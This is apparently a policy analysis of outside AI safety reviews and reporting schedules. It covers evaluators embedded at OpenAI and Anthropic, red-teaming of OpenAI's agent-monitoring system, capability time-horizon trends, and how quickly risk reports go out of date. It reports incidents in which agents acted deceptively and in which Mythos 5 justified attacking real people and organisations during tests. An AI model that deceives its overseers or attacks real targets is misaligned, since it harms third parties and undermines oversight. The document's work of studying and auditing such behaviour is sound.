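Some reviewers now work on a developer's premises. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to attack its internal system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, the news outlet CNA reports. OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public summary is too broad to show how serious the weaknesses were. The reviewers said the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*.

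In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, desks and access to internal tools much like those its own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, which is a little generous because a bank can't choose its regulator.

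METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Organisations in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish without permission. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. That tier doesn't meet Anthropic's own condition that reviewers be free to publish.

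OpenAI followed in November by signing agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will check the quality of the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI hopes the four organisations will find failures its own staff did not anticipate.

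| Reviewer, company and period | What they check | Access | Control over publication | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report, March to May 2026 | The argument about automated research | Unpublished evidence, answers to questions | Anthropic could veto the review | METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, three weeks from July 2026 | Internal monitoring | Code, documents, some technical staff | Summary only; OpenAI could redact, and reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions | CNA |
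| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Models, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions, on which METR may comment | Infobae |
| Apollo at OpenAI, four months from November 2026 | Four claims about covert misbehaviour | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* |
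| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety documents | No public results on models used only internally | thezvi |

In all five cases, the developer chose the reviewer or agreed to give it access. Under the Code, signatories also appoint their own evaluators.

Under one unusual term, Apollo can publish what its researchers learn from talking to OpenAI's staff only if they can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This prevents Apollo from publishing a misunderstood remark as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that may exist only in an employee's memory.

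OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise because they are brief, and the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. None of the four provides for a procedural audit, which would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and calls this a first phase.

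A dispute over firings has made outside access more sensitive. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the break-in. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and denies punishing them for speaking up about safety.

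It is unclear from the public statements who is right. But reviewers inside a company learn a lot by talking to employees, and an employee who isn't sure what they may say to METR will probably say less.

### Whether review makes a finding trustworthy

Reviewers have found things that developers missed or described wrongly. Readers of Anthropic's February report could not have discovered that one person in the survey hadn't answered the question. When a reviewer with access to the evidence identifies a specific error, the claim is usually credible.

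Approval is harder to interpret. A clean review, like a clean test result, is weak evidence if the reviewer was unlikely to notice a problem, and a hurried review of selected documents can be worded the same way as a thorough one.

A developer's right to veto a review also makes silence hard to interpret, because the developer could secretly block an unfavourable review and the public would never learn that the reviewer had found a problem. Anthropic avoided much of this uncertainty by allowing METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

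Critics also worry that reviewers will be gentle with a developer they depend on, including for income. OpenAI commissioned Apollo Research's test of o3 in 2025, and Apollo has since announced that it is changing from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits while pursuing a stated mission. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR, a non-profit, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably risk displeasing a company.

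Reviewers can't buy access, and a developer can stop inviting one it dislikes. The record so far is mildly encouraging. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. A harder test would be a review concluding that a company should not release a profitable model.

The same few organisations do most of the outside reviews. METR appears in three of the five rows of the table and has a separate agreement with OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about several companies. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would receive as much material as employees do and spend most of their time keeping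 up with it. Krell still prefers the arrangement to having none, and thinks the number of reviewers should grow with the models' capabilities.

Outside reviewers also differ in expertise. METR writes that it doesn't know enough about biological weapons and cybersecurity to judge whether AI research is a good early warning for those fields, and it didn't review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio knows far more about biology, but it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. There may be good reasons for caution with biological details, but these limits leave outsiders with the least independent information about one of the hazards that worry developers most.

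A second opinion adds little if both parties use the same methods. Outside reviewers increasingly rely on AI models to read records that are too long for people, and sometimes they use the developer's own models. METR did this when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, relying mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. METR's researchers checked the AI-written summaries and found that one left out how plainly deceptive an agent had been. A reviewer with less time might have missed the omission. Using another company's model as a second reader would make the two opinions more independent.

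Reviewers may also not have checked a developer's repairs. After the summer pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses. CNA notes that the two organisations had not verified this. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so their findings may not describe the current system. OpenAI has agreed in principle to let METR assess its monitoring more broadly, and that assessment could cover the repairs if its scope allows.

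Developers defend the restrictions mainly by saying that they have secrets to protect. Companies fear that evaluators could carry what they learn to a rival, and Anthropic points out that some details of its safety work would help attackers. These worries have some basis, as METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds secrets from several frontier developers is an attractive target.

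Secrecy justifies keeping reviewers' laptops in the building and removing details of a model's design from their reports, but not hiding that something has been removed. Anthropic lets METR say publicly whether a redaction was justified, as long as METR doesn't reveal what it covered, and OpenAI lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The summer pilot at OpenAI had no such term, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

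## How fast hazards change and how often developers report

A report on a model's hazards starts to go out of date after the last day its evidence covers. METR and Redwood's findings on OpenAI's monitoring described the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it. How outdated a report becomes depends on how fast models gain abilities, how long the developer takes to publish, and how long readers wait for the next report.

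### Measuring the pace

The best-known measure of speed is the length of task a model can finish, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

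The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

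In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the time horizon of the leading models doubles every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024. Progress seems to have sped up, but the doubling times depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of tasks gave 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those since 2024. The January figures are also approximate because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements that March.

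The strongest models are hard to measure because they solve nearly all the test tasks. Of METR's 228 tasks, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). By May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

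METR responded with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models may therefore be improving faster at dangerous tasks than at helping people test for them.

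Two independent analyses show which of METR's figures are the most reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That error wouldn't affect the doubling time if it multiplied every horizon by the same amount. The doubling time could be wrong, though, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

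In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that some doublings of the task length AI models can handle are harder than others. For models, a 30-minute task is only slightly more difficult than a two-minute one, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress will therefore look faster than it was over a period in which models moved from two-minute to 30-minute tasks.

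The UK AI Security Institute similarly measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. That estimate predates Mythos Preview, the first model in the institute's tests to take over its simulated company network.

Real work is messier than any of these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what models can do inside companies. From June to October, the length of task that agents at OpenAI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the trend predicted.

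The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support Naam on how capable agents are, but less clearly on how fast they are improving. In October, agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon at OpenAI was only a few hours. But they had succeeded at 23% of such tasks in March, and by October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. The task length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Part of that change could be due to researchers learning which tasks to give them.

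Intervals between releases are a cruder measure, since they reflect business and safety decisions as well as model capability. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5 in June, about two months apart. Internal development is at least as fast. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in the autumn, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

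METR also examined Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which included these unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. People who see only the public models could reasonably miss this acceleration.

### Steady trends and sudden jumps

A smooth trend in ability can produce a sudden jump in what people achieve with it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had recently resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. That annual rate is 16 times the previous record of four in a year.

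Nothing in METR's data rose by a factor of 16 in those months. A famous problem counts as solved only when the proof is complete, so years of progress towards it may not appear in the count. Once models can solve one problem of a certain difficulty, they can probably solve many others. Companies may also have tried more of these problems, which would raise the count without any change in ability.

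A hazard that depends on a long chain of steps can grow quickly even when the model improves steadily at each step. Suppose a fraud requires a model to get ten steps right. If the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time, it completes the fraud in about 3% of attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. A developer testing single steps would see steady improvement over this range, while a bank facing the same number of attempts would see about twelve times as many successful frauds.

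A report can therefore be accurate when it comes out and badly misleading a few months later. Developers can reduce this problem by reporting how often models complete each step of a task as well as whether they complete the whole task. The step results give some warning before the whole-task result changes.

### The reporting calendar

Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models as of a "coverage date". Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a report covers every model available to the public on that date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those in an earlier report. A report may also include newer information, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it is complete.

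Signatories of the *Code of Practice* send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market, and keep the report up to date. They also assess whether their overall framework is still adequate. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the scientific evidence for governments but does not specify when a particular company must act.

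| Document or law | Regular schedule | Events that require something sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months, with a coverage date at most 30 days before publication | Public release of a significantly more capable model; within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks |
| EU Code, Model Report (Measure 7.6) | At least every 6 months for a signatory's most capable models | Reasons to think that the case for accepting the risks no longer holds |
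| EU Code, framework assessment (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months | Serious incidents, near misses or other changes that undermine the framework |
| EU Code, incident report (Measure 9.3) | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of risks from internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | Report with each new frontier model; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
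| New York, RAISE Act | Framework review every year | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| International AI Safety Report | Roughly yearly, in January 2025 and February 2026 | Shorter "Key Updates", two of them in late 2025 |

California's summaries of internal use cover the models that outsiders know least about. But developers send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the public doesn't see them.

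The Code requires signatories to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm to people, property or the environment within fifteen. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins dated from April 2026, but the company found them only in July, so even a one-hour deadline would have left a gap of three months. Only monitoring can shorten the time it takes a company to discover an incident.

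### How stale a report becomes

Suppose a measured ability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). If a company publishes *L* months after its coverage date and then waits *T* months before publishing again, the evidence in the old report is *T* + *L* months old when the new one arrives. By then the ability has grown by

2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*).

If the lag is one month and the ability doubles every four months, the ability is 2.0 times the reported level after a three-month interval and 3.4 times after a six-month one. If the doubling time is seven months, the figures are 1.5 and 2.0. The table repeats the calculation with the published estimates and the same lag.

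| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth with reports every 3 months | Growth with reports every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.6 times | 5.3 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking tasks | 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

These values apply at the end of each cycle, when the report is oldest. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic's latest Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July. On 5 December its evidence was 143 days old. Since the coverage date, task lengths would have grown by a factor of 2.1 at a doubling time of 131 days, or 3.1 at 89 days.

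The increase could be even faster inside Anthropic. If growth in task lengths there sped up as much as the company's benchmark index did, the doubling time would fall from 89 days to about 47, and task lengths would increase 24-fold in seven months. Nobody has shown that the two measures speed up together, so this calculation is a reason to measure internal models often, not a forecast.

The lag matters as much as the interval because the formula uses only their sum. Anthropic based its first such report, a 2025 pilot, largely on evidence up to 20 August and published it on 28 October, 69 days later (Anthropic, 2025). The present limit of 30 days is more than five weeks shorter.

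If readers should never be more than one doubling behind, *T* + *L* can't exceed *d*. With a 30-day lag and a doubling time of 131 days, a company has to publish at least every 101 days. If the doubling time is 89 days, it has to publish about every two months, which is more often than Anthropic has promised.

### Does the calendar fall too far behind?

Critics of calendar reporting can use these figures to argue as follows:

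1. Models' measured abilities double every three to eight months.
2. Capability hazards grow roughly in step with those abilities.
3. A regular report can be seven months old before the next one replaces it.
4. People rely on the latest report when they decide how to protect themselves.
5. So, late in each cycle, people are preparing for hazards that may have grown to between two and five times the reported size.

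The second premise is the weakest. Forging a hospital director's letter is perhaps a ten-minute task, so a model that can already do it adds little to the fraud by learning to do twenty-hour tasks. The hospital's payment rule matters far more. But in a scam that takes weeks of conversation and bookkeeping, the length of task a model can manage limits how much of the work it can take over. Some hazards will therefore stay flat for years while others jump, as the mathematical results did. The staleness formula shows how out of date a measurement is, but it doesn't show how much more harm people will suffer.

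METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related fields. They are a reasonable guide to hacking and automated AI research, but a weak one to biological weapons or manipulation. Nobody has a comparable trend line for those hazards, so developers have to set a reporting schedule without being able to calculate how quickly a report will go out of date.

The fourth premise doesn't apply to a developer's own safety team, which sees new test results every week and doesn't wait for the published report. It does apply to hospitals, banks, regulators and rival developers, which have much less information. The argument therefore matters most for these outsiders, and is fairly strong in their case.

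Defenders of regular reports can also argue that the calendar isn't the only prompt for a new assessment. The Code's signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, which they must describe and justify in their frameworks. Unlike a calendar, a trigger based on training compute adjusts to the pace of development. If a company tests its model whenever training compute doubles, and compute starts to double twice as fast, the tests come twice as often without anyone changing the rule.

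Anthropic's off-cycle updates work in a similar way. In April 2026, between its two Risk Reports, the company published an analysis of Mythos Preview. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. This gave readers some warning four months before Anthropic raised the rating in its August report.

Both of Anthropic's triggers depend on the company itself determining that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones. The 30-day clock for an internal model starts on the day Anthropic makes that determination, so it doesn't start if staff are slow to test the model or disagree about what counts as significant. The EU's triggers are less open to this problem when a company defines them by something it can count, such as compute or the number of users. But they require only a test, and a light test may miss a hazard that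 nobody expected.

Reporting more often can also make the reports worse. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. In a 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation, and said the delay had made the tests better. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Anthropic also found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

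A poor measurement can be as inaccurate as an old one. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. At a doubling time of 89 days, the frontier takes about eight weeks to rise that much. A developer that publishes two months earlier by measuring less carefully could easily lose as much accuracy as it gains. METR's evaluations take at least one or two weeks, partly because people have to check whether a model cheated, so some lag is unavoidable.

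Developers can publish some findings more often than others. The August Risk Report was 186 pages long, too long for any company to rewrite every month. But a company could update a few measurements monthly, each with its own date, and revise the full argument less often. OpenAI has started to do something like this for one hazard. In September 2026 it published measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, and in November it published a fuller set. It wants the law to require such reports from every laboratory.

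### What moved between February and August 2026

Anthropic's two Risk Reports of 2026 allow a direct comparison across one cycle.

| Threat model | February | August | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low | Low | Models attacked real targets during outside tests |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low | Anthropic discovered the missing classifiers |
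| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Low | Substantial uncertainty remains |
| Automated research | Very low, according to METR | Low | Models had outgrown the best tests |

Accounts of the last row differ. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", while METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives February's rating as "very low". Both accounts are consistent with Anthropic having become less sure of its case.

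Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of an incident that happened after the report's coverage date. Between 25 and 28 July, at least ten days after that date, the UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked real people and organisations. Anthropic could have left the incident for its next report, up to six months later, but included it in this one. It raised the rating although it hadn't yet read the transcripts and thought its existing arguments probably still supported "very low".

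That decision was cautious, but it meant the rating came before the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the company was still analysing the incident on 31 August. The replays showing how Mythos 5 had justified the attack to itself appeared on 23 October, ten weeks after the report, so the report doesn't explain why the model behaved as it did.

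The change in the second row came from a failure that was already under way in February. The biological classifiers had been missing from Anthropic's feedback platforms since May 2025, so the first report was wrong when it came out. More frequent reports would not have fixed this unless somebody had also checked the classifiers. Readers can't tell from a changed rating whether the earlier evidence was out of date or wrong, and the two problems need different remedies.

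Anthropic also revised its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated research between February and August, so a "low" rating in February may not refer to the same danger as a "low" rating in August.

The August report went out of date fastest on automated research. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic said in August it didn't believe its models had crossed the threshold, which they could cross by doubling the pace of AI progress. In an investigation published on 5 November, METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Its best guess was that AI's contribution explained about 80% of the speed-up, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

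Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. If so, the most consequential rating in the August report held for less than three months. Zvi also traces how the estimated speed-up rose in the meantime. It was at least 1.5 times in the documentation for one new Claude model, about 1.7 in the documentation for another, and 1.9 in METR's estimate six weeks after the first of these. Only people who followed each model's release, and not just the Risk Report, saw the change coming.

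Even so, the August report won over Zvi, who had doubted that periodic reports would be useful. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

### Forecasting the next threshold

A forecast can partly make up for a report's age by giving readers an idea of what to expect before the next one. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires such forecasts. A signatory sorts most systemic risks into tiers, and for each of these risks it must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

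Suppose a company's best model can complete hacking tasks of 8 hours, and the next tier begins at 40 hours. The model's horizon has to grow fivefold, which takes about 2.3 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 to 196 days, the company would expect to reach the tier in 7 to 15 months.

That range is too narrow because it assumes that the starting horizon is exactly 8 hours. If the true horizon could be 2.3 times longer or shorter, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the range widens to between 3 and 23 months, and a single date would hide most of that uncertainty. An error in the starting horizon cancels out when a company calculates how stale its report is, but not when it compares its model with a fixed threshold.

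Developers have found such predictions difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for tests that would give warning before a model reached a threshold, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company admitted that it couldn't confidently predict such a margin and had relied on rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while abilities rose smoothly, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

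Outside experts have also underestimated how much AI would speed up Anthropic's research. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Forecasting can still be useful after one miss, but the miss suggests that companies should plan for the early end of their forecast range, since adding safeguards too early usually does less harm than adding them too late.

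Forecasts are more useful if somebody checks them. A company that records "40% likely by June" in its framework can compare that with what happened, and after a dozen forecasts it will know whether it tends to be too slow. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires companies to make these estimates but not to score old ones. Adding a line to the framework for the previous forecast and its result would take little effort.

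### A foresight unit for the AI Office

Regulators need to look ahead too. When the Code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter published a statement about what the Commission should do next. They worried that the AI Office lacked the capacity to follow trends at the frontier of AI. They wrote that its staff were excellent but few, and always working to urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier and consider what it meant for the Office.

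They proposed a foresight unit whose members have a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They also wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and much higher pay than usual, modelled on the UK AI Security Institute. Without faster hiring and higher pay, the people who could do the work would probably work for a developer instead.

A foresight unit would have an advantage over any single company's forecasters because the AI Office receives every signatory's framework, while each signatory has to guess about the others' unreleased models. If four developers each expected to reach the next tier for cyber offence within a year, the unit could warn hospitals and power companies without revealing which developer was ahead. It could also ask why a fifth developer expected to take three years.

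The unit would still depend on what companies choose to put in their forecasts. The same experts suggested reviewing the Code itself about every two years, to give companies predictable rules, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. At METR's slowest doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about 13-fold in two years. Much of the Code can remain usable despite that growth because it prescribes procedures, not levels of ability. Its lists of known risks and example methods will become outdated sooner, and the experts wanted the Office to supplement them with continuous guidance. Writing that guidance in time requires staff dedicated to tracking changes.
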